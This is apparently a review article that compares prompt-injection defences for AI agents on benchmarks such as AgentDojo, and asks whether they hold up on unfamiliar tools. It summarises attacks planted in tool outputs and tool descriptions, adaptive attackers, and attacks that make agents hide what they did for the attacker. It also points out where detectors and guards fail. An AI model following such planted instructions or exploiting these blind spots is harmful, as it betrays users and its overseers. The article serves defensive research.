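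Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the lookup's performance with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of unsafe steps caught) and is 1 for a perfect detector. When training and test steps came from all four suites, the lookup scored 0.901. It did so well because 40 of the 51 tools had the same label every time they appeared. When the researchers held out one suite at a time for testing, F1 fell to 0.495.

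Only 211 of the 1,220 held-out steps (17.3%) used a tool name that appeared in another suite.

| Held-out steps | Unsafe steps caught | Unsafe steps missed | Safe steps flagged | Safe steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name seen in training | 137 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| Tool name new | 0 | 209 | 0 | 800 |

The lookup allowed every step that used a tool with a new name, so it missed all the unsafe ones. For familiar names it flagged nearly everything, so it could hardly tell safe steps from unsafe ones there either. The overall F1 of 0.495 combines these two failures. Recognising a tool's name does little to guarantee accurate detection, because the same tool can be mostly harmful in one suite's test cases and mostly harmless in another's.

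### Renaming the tools

A guard based on a large language model may react to tool names even though it has no table of them. To test this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 of the steps, half safe and half unsafe, and replaced the tool names with meaningless identifiers. They kept the arguments and the tools' descriptions, apart from any names in them. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna about each version three times, because these models can give different answers to the same question.

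The new names raised Claude Haiku 4.5's blocking rate by 11.5 percentage points. It had already blocked every unsafe step, so the whole increase came from safe steps, where the rate rose from about 53% to 76%. Counting only missed attacks would not have revealed this change. The same renaming raised GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate by 1.0 point, which could be chance. A compressed copy of TS-Guard gives the same answer every time, so it needed only one run per version. It changed its decision on 3 of 63 steps.

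The result for Haiku shows that names alone can change a guard's decisions, but not how often this happens. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku because it had reacted most strongly to another cue in an earlier comparison. All the safe steps had planted text in their history, which makes them harder than ordinary work. With so few steps, the true effect on Haiku could plausibly be from 3 to 21 points. Real tools have descriptive names, so a meaningless identifier is probably a harsher test than a new payment tool would be.

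### The same call in another format

New software can change the form of a call as well as its name. Coding agents often act through one general tool that runs commands, so a hotel booking or payment becomes text inside that tool's argument. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the AgentDojo steps in this form. A program made the changes and checked that it could recover the original tool and arguments from each rewritten step.

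TS-Guard was trained on tool calls written in JSON, a structured format. It wrongly blocked 7.8% of safe steps in JSON and 29% when they were written as shell commands. For three other specialised guards, the share of safe steps wrongly blocked rose by 27 to 47 percentage points, although two of them already blocked at least 40% in JSON. StepGuard, a fifth specialised guard also trained on JSON calls, barely changed. The large general-purpose models also changed little, with false alarms rising by at most 2.5 points.

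StepGuard's training examples included different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to attend to what a call does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had only five specialised guards to compare, so they couldn't tell what made the difference. They found a simple fix for their own rewritten calls by converting each command back into the original format before passing it to the guard. That wouldn't work for arbitrary code, where there may be no single tool call to recover.

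### Detectors that read text

Filters that scan text for planted instructions are trained on datasets, so a dataset left out of training can stand in for a new tool. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, including InjecAgent, whose attacks arrive in tool outputs. Fomin used them to train classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes each text. Fomin tested the classifiers first on unseen examples from the same datasets, and then with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which leaves each dataset out of training in turn and tests on it.

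With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC (another name for AUROC) fell from 0.996 in the first test to 0.912 in the second. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. These figures are averages, and the classifiers differed much more when InjecAgent was held out. The Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while one based on a small Qwen model caught none, although both had near-perfect scores in the first test.

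One possible reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Several of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks and several only harmless text, so for those datasets, knowing the source is enough to give the right answer. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a text's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. Removing the 14 features that Fomin identified as dataset shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard methods for improving generalisation did not close the gap.

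A detector can also make different kinds of errors on different subjects. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DistilBERT detector that reached an F1 of 0.983 on familiar kinds of text. On text about code, it caught only 43.5% of attacks but raised few false alarms. On legal text, it caught 99% of attacks but flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages, though that rate varied widely between training runs. A simpler word-based detector also flagged a quarter of the harmless legal passages, but it caught 92% of the attacks in text about code. The DistilBERT detector could therefore miss many attacks in a coding suite and block too much harmless text in a legal one.

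Shire and Kim also reformatted harmless prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON as a tool might return them. The DistilBERT detector flagged 78% of the reformatted prompts. This is not an estimate for everyday tool output, because Shire and Kim deliberately chose prompts that resemble attacks, and the detector flagged 47% of such prompts even before reformatting.

Released detectors have similar trouble when a developer chooses a threshold on one kind of text and uses it on another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for ProtectAI and two sizes of PromptGuard2 so that each flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts. At those thresholds, the detectors missed 53% to 84% of direct injections and 69% to 97% of injections hidden in emails and tables to change the model's output. On average, they rated the missed attacks less than 1% likely to be attacks.

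ProtectAI also flagged 40% of the harmless documents in the same set. Its AUROC there was 0.424, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold would make it useful on these documents. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the hidden injections at its old threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909. Most of its failure came from the threshold, so a developer with labelled examples of such documents could correct much of it by choosing a new threshold, without retraining the model.

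## Do defences that never name a tool avoid the problem?

Two kinds of defence need no list of tools. One is to train the agent model to ignore planted instructions. The other is to add a cleaner, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove such instructions.

In published tests, both kinds also stopped attacks in suites their developers had not prepared them for, though they did much better in some suites than in others. But developers still have to choose which attacks to train and test with. A defence that handles only those attacks can seem robust, just as one tested only on its listed tools can.

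### One cleaner on four benchmarks

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two cleaners, which they call firewalls. Before each tool call runs, the Minimizer reads the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes private information that the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer reads each tool result alongside the user's request and removes any planted text that asks for something unrelated to the request, keeping the result in the same format.

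Each cleaner is an ordinary language model with a short set of instructions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave the Sanitizer the same instructions for every model and benchmark. They contrast this with PromptArmor, an earlier cleaner whose developers wrote separate instructions for each benchmark.

The table compares GPT-4o with no defence to GPT-4o with the Sanitizer. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility. Agent Security Bench is a set of two-step tasks in which the attacker wants the agent to call a particular tool. τ-bench tests agents in conversations with a user.

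| Benchmark | Utility, no attack (%) | Utility, under attack (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 83.0 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 69.2 | 57.7 → 0.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 72.8 → 64.3 | 68.8 → 63.4 | 68.8 → 16.3 |
| InjecAgent | – | – | 8.3 → 0.3 |
| τ-bench | 51.7 → 59.1 | 47.4 → 63.9 | 56.1 → 0.0 |

These results are good evidence that a cleaner can work with tools nobody has described to it in advance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but that doesn't fit the 16.3% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench. They attribute that figure to the benchmark counting any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

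The Minimizer did less well on AgentDojo, where it lowered the ASR only to 18.2% and reduced utility without an attack by 13 points. It mainly helps against attempts to steal data. Under another of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, it cut the ASR from 60.6% to 14.9% in Slack, but only from 37.7% to 22.5% in Banking, probably because a fraudulent payment needn't contain any private information. So even a defence that never names a tool can work better for some tools than others.

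### Lost work in Slack

The Sanitizer stopped almost every fixed attack in all four AgentDojo suites, but its cost varied. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Suite | Utility, no attack: undefended → Sanitizer (%) | ASR: undefended → Sanitizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 91.7 → 77.1 | 37.7 → 0.0 |
| Slack | 92.1 → 60.3 | 60.6 → 0.0 |
| Travel | 75.0 → 70.0 | 26.9 → 0.0 |
| Workspace | 73.3 → 63.3 | 11.6 → 0.1 |

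The loss in Slack is about 32 points, or nearly seven of the suite's 21 tasks. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar loss there of 30 points, but Qwen3-32B lost nothing, so the tools alone don't determine the size of the loss. The four suites average 67.7% with the Sanitizer, but the paper's main results give 74.1%, so the true loss on AgentDojo may be larger than the first table suggests.

To find out why utility fell, Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer. In two of them, the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. In the other seven, it had kept the necessary information, and they attributed the failures to ordinary variation between runs. Such variation doesn't easily explain the size of the loss in Slack, because it should raise utility about as often as it lowers it. Rewriting a tool result may make an agent more likely to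 fail even when the rewrite keeps all the information the agent needs.

The study also didn't test whether the Sanitizer would keep a helpful instruction, such as AgentDyn's message about a one-time password. To keep it, the Sanitizer would have to recognise that the message is related to the user's task.

### Benchmarks that a simple defence can beat

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that if a defence as simple as two firewalls gets near-perfect scores, the benchmarks are too weak to support strong claims about any defence, including this one.

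They found several faults in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could finish the task. Some of AgentDojo's checks are also too strict. One task asks the agent to send a colleague a summary, and the check fails if the colleague receives two messages, even if one is the right summary. Repairing these faults raised the undefended agent's utility under one attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. On the repaired version, the agent with the Sanitizer scored 72.6%, almost the same as without it.

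Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them, then counts a call to one as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR with no defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. This fix lowered the ASR more than the Sanitizer had. Bhagwatkar's team advises researchers to stop using the scores from Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent.

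They also built a stronger, three-stage test for AgentDojo's Slack suite. The first stage used an existing attack, the second used hand-written deceptive text, and the third used a language model that knew about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds. An attack moved to the next stage only if it had failed so far.

| Defence | Stage 1 (%) | Added by stage 2 (%) | Added by stage 3 (%) | Total ASR (%) |
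|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

The tools and tasks were the same at every stage, so only the attacks can explain the Sanitizer's change from zero to 30%. Nobody ran the later stages on the other three suites or on the other benchmarks. The study therefore shows that the Sanitizer's resistance to familiar attacks carries over to other tools, but not whether its resistance to stronger attacks does too.

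### Training on text without tools

Peng and colleagues took SecOPD's roughly 19,000 text-only training examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. During training, the model answers a request whose accompanying text includes an injection. An unchanged copy of the model gets the same request without the injection and scores each word, or piece of a word, in the answer by how likely the copy would have been to write it. If the answer follows both the user's request and the injection, training can discourage only the part that follows the injection.

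They also used Meta SecAlign's method, which compares whole answers, to train the same Qwen model on the same data. The results below are for one fixed AgentDojo attack, broken down by suite.

| Suite | ASR, undefended (%) | ASR, Meta SecAlign (%) | ASR, SecOPD (%) | Utility under attack: undefended → SecOPD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 39.6 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 77.8 → 68.1 |
| Slack | 67.6 | 31.4 | 24.8 | 72.4 → 50.5 |
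| Travel | 42.1 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 55.7 → 70.0 |
| Workspace | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 77.9 → 90.7 |

Both methods reduced successful attacks in every suite, so what a model learns from plain text can carry over to tool use. But with both methods, far more attacks still succeeded in Slack than in any other suite. Under attack, SecOPD completed fewer user tasks in Banking and Slack but more in Travel and Workspace, so an average across suites hides changes in opposite directions.

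SecOPD doesn't need a list of tools, but the software around the model must mark which text is trusted. This is easy with a new tool, because the software can mark everything the tool returns as untrusted. It is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list in an email. Peng and colleagues say their method can't protect agents that have to work out from context which instructions to trust.

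The choice of attack made a large difference here too. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack succeeded almost equally often against the Meta SecAlign version (5.5%) and SecOPD (4.7%). Peng and colleagues then used PISmith, which trains an attacking model against one particular defence, on text tasks without tools. With ten tries per task, PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time against the Meta SecAlign version and 9.0% against SecOPD.

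### When more attacks make worse training data

Developers often run an automated attacker against a model, collect the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bigger collection of attacks produces a more secure agent, using two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

They ran both programs on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDyn. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the totals were nearly the same, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

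They then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by having it imitate correct behaviour and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo, ten from each suite, and three attacks that weren't in the training data. One attack used fixed text, and the other two revised theirs up to about 250 times. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful attack worked on. Its last column is for He and colleagues' own attack program.

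| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups. But two of those differences are only one or two pairs, and both are for Llama, where the collections were almost equal in size. Most of the evidence is therefore the gap between 11 and 19 for Qwen3-4B. Some of that gap could exist because the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was better at finishing any task, including the attacker's. It completed more user tasks when nobody was attacking (60.8% against 54.6%).

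The test pairs were also unusually hard. Help Net Security notes that He and colleagues chose pairs on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are useful for comparing defences, but they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo.

He and colleagues think the attack programs kept repeating a few techniques in different words. To measure this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a smaller set of techniques. Another model rated how well those techniques explained new attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. A model trained on such a collection in effect learns a list of known techniques instead of a list of known tools.

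Their own program, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before.

```
coverage reward = success × (1 − explained)
```

`success` is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and `explained` is the rating from the other model. A failed attack gets 0, however original it is. A working attack gets 0.1 if known techniques explain it almost completely, with a rating of 0.9, and 0.8 if its rating is 0.2.

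PIPETTE's collections reached variety ratings of about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, and produced the most secure agent in every set-up. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama. He and colleagues also haven't checked the ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that repeated techniques are the sole cause of the gap.

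### Fixed attacks can hide the difference

The full PIPETTE method also changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether its planned calls serve the user's request. Neither check refers to a particular tool.

He and colleagues compared this method, PIPETTE, with SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B. Under five fixed AgentDojo attacks, the average attack success rate was 17.7% with no defence, 0.52% with SecOPD and 0.48% with PIPETTE. Under the stronger of the two attacks that revised their text, it was 70% with no defence, 30% with SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE. These three figures come from the same 40 hard pairs, so 5% is two pairs. Still, a tester who ran only the fixed attacks would have found no meaningful difference between the two defences.

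PIPETTE kept nearly all of this model's usefulness. Without an attack, the agent completed 92.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 93.8% undefended and 84.5% with SecOPD. (Peng and colleagues had measured a smaller loss for SecOPD, from 92.8% to 90.7%.)

These results are evidence of transfer, because PIPETTE was trained on AgentDyn's tasks and tested on AgentDojo's. An early stage of training used some of AgentDojo's weaker attacks, but He and colleagues left those out of the test. However, the two benchmarks share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, so the experiment tests new tasks and attacks more thoroughly than new tools.

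PIPETTE also reduced the average ASR for Qwen3.6-27B on Agent Security Bench from 21.4% to 0.55%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in that benchmark, so this result is weaker evidence than such a large drop would otherwise be.

### Large commercial models in different settings

AI companies also train their main models to resist injections, and some publish results for different settings, such as writing code, calling tools, browsing the web or operating a computer through its graphical interface. Comparing these results is a rough way to see whether a model's resistance in one setting carries over to another.

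In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection did not carry over from coding to a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Testing the model only on coding would have given a badly misleading picture of its security.

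Newer models resist injections much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report it published in July 2026 on the model's abilities and safety) states that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injections in coding, computer use and browser use. The table gives the figures by setting. The test from Gray Swan, a security company, covers several settings at once.

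| Model | Setting | Attempts | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 8.5 |

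The coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), and the browser result and the Claude scores on Gray Swan's test come from The Decoder. The GPT scores are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The companies may have used different versions of the test or different safeguards, so the table is better for comparing models from one company than for ranking the two companies.

No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is a strong result, though a true success rate of about 2% on similar scenarios could still produce it. The figures also barely cover ordinary tool use. OpenAI gives a single score for coding, tool use and computer use, so the average could hide a weakness in one of them. It has also dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too well on them to show any difference.

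Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test than in Gray Swan's. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that failure rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. The difference may arise because OpenAI both trained and tested Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, while Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks come from outside competitions. But the two tests also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the gap alone can't show that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular.

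### Attacks that work in many scenarios

Many attacks carry over, which gives some reason to hope that resistance can too. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition in which 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending one, all running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. After a public round with ten scenarios, the organisers ran 17,585 contests in 21 scenarios they had kept back.

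The 1,433 winning attacks fall into ten groups by the kind of persuasion they used. Four of these groups each won in several scenarios, and together they contained 664 attacks (46%) and covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. For example, the same approach worked on an agent that approved expenses and on one that ordered industrial supplies. The other six groups were each concentrated in a single scenario.

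The change of scenarios also affected the attackers' rankings. One team's agent, which identified the type of scenario and then chose a specialised attack, fell at least 13 places when the scenarios were new. Another team's agent, which used general methods everywhere, rose at least 13 places. These are only two teams, but their results fit the idea that attackers, like defenders, can rely too much on familiar examples.

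If a few attack approaches work against many agents, training a model to resist them might protect it in many suites. This is an inference, because Lambda measured how well attacks carried over, not how well defences did. Many of the defending agents also had to give a verdict or a risk score, which is a different task from choosing tool calls. Some of the attacks that worked in more than one scenario may also depend on a weakness of gpt-oss-20b that other models lack.

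A defender that blocks one example of an approach may still fail to block the next, even when the scenario and the tools are the same. About 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed.

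## Why can coverage of listed tools look like robustness?

A defence can have a low attack success rate (ASR) in a test and still fail with new tools. The test may use only tools on the defence's list, or it may report an average across suites that hides the one where the defence fails. Attacks may rarely succeed in the test even without a defence, or the defence may stop them by blocking nearly everything. In each case, the reported ASR can be accurate but make the defence look more secure than it is.

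### Testing a list on its own suite

Suppose a developer writes rules for the banking tools and then tests them on the banking suite. If every attacker goal in the suite needs a listed tool, a low ASR shows that the rules work and that the list is complete for banking. It doesn't show what happens when a tool has no rule, because the suite never tests that case.

Let c be the share of attack cases in which the attacker needs a listed tool. The overall rate is then a weighted average.

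```
ASR = c × (ASR for listed tools) + (1 − c) × (ASR for unlisted tools)
```

In an invented example, 2% of attacks succeed when the attacker needs a listed tool and 50% succeed when the attacker needs an unlisted one. On the developer's suite, c is 1, so the ASR is 2%. On a suite where c is 0.6, the ASR is 21.2%, even though the rules for the listed tools work just as well.

Tool coverage doesn't measure c, because it counts every call, including harmless ones. An agent might make 19 harmless calls to listed file-reading tools, then one harmful call to an unlisted payment tool. Coverage for that run would be 95%, but no rule would have checked the payment.

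A large number of attack cases can also make a test of a tool list look more thorough than it is. AgentDojo's Slack suite has 105 cases but only five attacker goals, each paired with 21 user tasks. A list that includes the tools for those five goals covers all 105 cases.

Defences that track where data came from also depend on completeness. *AutoDojo* describes CaMeL and ROPE as immune to reworded injections if their policies are specified correctly. But its AgentDojo tests of CaMeL used policies that CaMeL's developers wrote for those suites, so the tests didn't measure how often people write incorrect policies for an unfamiliar suite.

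Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A developer is less likely to forget to label a source in a suite they have studied closely than in one that a customer connects later.

A trained detector can likewise do better on suites that were in its training data. For example, the lookup table of tool names did much worse on held-out suites.

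### How a large suite can hide a small one

The numbers of successful attacks in the next table are made up for illustration, but the case counts are the real ones from AgentDojo version 1.2.1, the version that Peng and colleagues tested.

| Suite | Attack cases | Successes, undefended | Successes, defended | ASR: undefended → defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 86 | 0 | 59.7 → 0.0 |
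| Slack | 105 | 80 | 34 | 76.2 → 32.4 |
| Travel | 140 | 75 | 30 | 53.6 → 21.4 |
| Workspace | 560 | 56 | 6 | 10.0 → 1.1 |
| All cases pooled | 949 | 297 | 70 | 31.3 → 7.4 |
| Mean of the four suites | – | – | – | 49.9 → 13.7 |

Pooling all the cases gives a defended ASR of 7.4%, while giving each suite equal weight gives 13.7%. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to use the agent in Slack couldn't tell from either one that nearly a third of attacks there still succeed. Slack and Travel account for 64 of the 70 successful attacks but only about a quarter of the cases.

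A complete failure in Slack would be almost as hard to see. If the defence stopped every attack in the other three suites but none in Slack, the pooled attack success rate would be 80 out of 949, or 8.4%.

The pooled rate also depends on how many cases the benchmark's designers wrote for each suite. If the success rate in each suite stayed the same, the invented defence would have scored about 10.6% on AgentDojo's original, smaller set, so it would seem to have improved when it hadn't changed.

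Real differences between suites can be just as large. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested an attack designed to make the agent return to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's goal. The agent's final reply is then less likely to mention what it did for the attacker. The table gives ASRs for agents with no defence. The last column is calculated from the four suites.

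| Model | Banking (%) | Slack (%) | Travel (%) | Workspace (%) | All cases (%) | Mean of suites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 88.9 | 96.2 | 82.1 | 32.5 | 55.4 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 76.2 | 62.9 | 18.4 | 38.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 28.2 | 47.8 | 65.7 |

All 105 Slack attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's attack success rate pooled across all four suites was below 50%. For every model, the workspace suite lowered the pooled rate to well below the rates in the other three suites.

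Lee and colleagues also tested Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's request. It lowered the pooled ASR for Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 11.2%, or 106 successful attacks. The Slack suite has 105 cases, so the pooled figure is consistent with Task Shield failing completely in Slack and stopping nearly every attack elsewhere. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires the rates for each suite.

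Users are also more likely to notice attacks in some suites than in others. Against GPT-4o-mini, about a quarter of the successful banking attacks left no trace in the agent's reply, compared with just over half in Slack. Lee and colleagues suggest that banking actions often produce a confirmation, which the agent passes on to the user. A company that relied on users to report problems might hear about a leak in banking sooner than one in Slack.

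Pooling results across tool sets can hide a weak spot, even in one of the better defences. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of GPT-4o-mini protected by ROPE, the standard attack succeeded in 6.4% of AgentDojo cases overall. The rate was zero in Banking, 6.4% in Travel and 15.2% in Slack. ROPE reduced the Slack rate from 71.4% with no defence, but the remaining 15.2% was still more than twice the pooled rate.

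### Suites with almost no attacks to stop

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. The same model also wrote Progent's rules, for which Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three suites with all the attacker goals. They left out the Travel suite, where the agent kept getting stuck in long loops.

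The tests used AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one, which was also designed to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's action. The figures are averages over three runs, and the utility column is for the standard attack.

| Suite | ASR, undefended (%) | ASR, Progent, standard attack (%) | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack (%) | Utility under attack: undefended → Progent (%) |
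|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 → 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 → 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 → 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 → 27.1 |

The undefended agent resisted every attack in the workspace suite, so Progent's zero successful attacks there are not evidence of security. Progent's only measurable effect in that suite was to halve the number of completed tasks.

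A zero everywhere could have meant that the test was broken, so Narisetty and colleagues looked for the cause. In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments. The planted text reached the agent in a calendar entry, but the agent ignored it and answered the user. The agent could also complete three of the six attacker goals when a user asked for them directly. Narisetty and colleagues concluded that this small model tends to keep answering the user when it has only been asked to read something. It is easier to divert in Banking and Slack, where the user wants it to act.

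Of the three suites, Banking gives the clearest evidence for Progent, because the ASR fell by nine tenths and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In Slack the ASR also fell sharply, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as before, so over-blocking may explain part of the fall in ASR. Workspace can't show whether Progent stops attacks, but including it lowers the mean defended ASR from about 6% to 4.2%.

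The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average, but Narisetty and colleagues warn against concluding that Progent is robust to attackers who know about it. The attack's wording may have persuaded the agent less often because it was also written to persuade the rule-writing model, so the low rate could come from a weak attack. They also tried only one adaptive design. In Slack, each run had only 40 cases, and repeating them three times doesn't add new tools or goals.

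Studies give different reasons for workspace's low rates. *AutoDojo* attributes them to long documents that stop agents from completing either the user's task or the injected one. Lee and colleagues suggest that workspace tasks take more steps and use more tools, which gives the agent more chances to skip the injection. But the suite isn't inherently safe, since the attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed mostly succeeded there.

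A defence can also look robust because the model already resists the attack. In *AutoDojo*'s AgentDojo tests, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases both with and without DRIFT, but adding DRIFT cut utility without an attack from 70.2% to 45.6%.

### Defences that stop everything

Under default-deny, which blocks any tool not on the list, a shorter list can lower the attack success rate (ASR). If the list were empty, the agent couldn't call any tools, so attacks that need a tool call would fail in every suite. This defence would seem to transfer perfectly if judged by ASR alone, but it would be useless because it would also block every legitimate tool call.

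CaMeL came close to this on AgentDyn. Its results on AgentDojo's Travel suite, which come from *AutoDojo*, are less extreme and more informative.

| Model | Utility, no attack: undefended → CaMeL (%) | ASR, standard attack: undefended → CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.0 → 10.0 | 43.6 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 → 25.0 | 50.7 → 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.0 → 55.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 |
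| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 80.0 → 60.0 | 17.9 → 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.0 → 70.0 | 1.4 → 5.0 |

CaMeL's only 0% attack success rate was with GPT-4o-mini, which completed just two of the 20 user tasks. Models that completed more tasks with CaMeL also tended to let more attacks through, up to 5.0% (seven attacks) for GPT-5.4-mini. The counts are small and the models differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that attacks on GPT-4o-mini failed because it completed so few tasks. But it is a good reason not to treat that result as CaMeL's normal level of security in Travel.

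One possible explanation is Travel's hotel-recommendation attacks, which need no harmful tool call. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that work through the agent's text rather than its actions. An agent that rarely gets as far as recommending a hotel would resist these attacks by accident, while a more capable agent could finish the task and pass the attacker's recommendation on to the user.

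CaMeL's results in Banking and Slack don't have this pattern. The standard attack never succeeded there with any of the five models, including GPT-5.4-mini, which completed 43.8% of Banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks with CaMeL. Those zeros are better evidence that the policies work, since the agent still completed a fair number of tasks. But the policies had been written for these suites, so the zeros are not evidence that they carry over to new tools.

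### Rankings across suites and attack surfaces

A test that covers several suites may still cover only one of the places where an attacker can put text. An agent reads a new tool's output, but it also reads the tool's description when choosing what to call, and the tool's supplier may write that description. A test that plants text only in tool outputs would therefore miss part of the risk of connecting a new tool.

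In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text in tool outputs and then in tool descriptions. They tested 13 models on all four AgentDojo suites and compared all 78 pairs of models. In 35 pairs (44.9%), the two models' ranking by average attack success rate (ASR) changed when the text moved. Within single suites, the share of pairs whose ranking changed ranged from 38.5% in Travel to 57.7% in Workspace.

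A model's average ASR can differ greatly between attacks through tool outputs and attacks through descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash had an ASR of 8.8% for tool outputs and 74.6% for descriptions, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack through tool outputs in all four suites, but attacks through descriptions succeeded between 18.1% and 40.5% of the time. A defence that did nothing would therefore get a perfect security score on GPT-5.4 if a developer tested it only with attacks through tool outputs.

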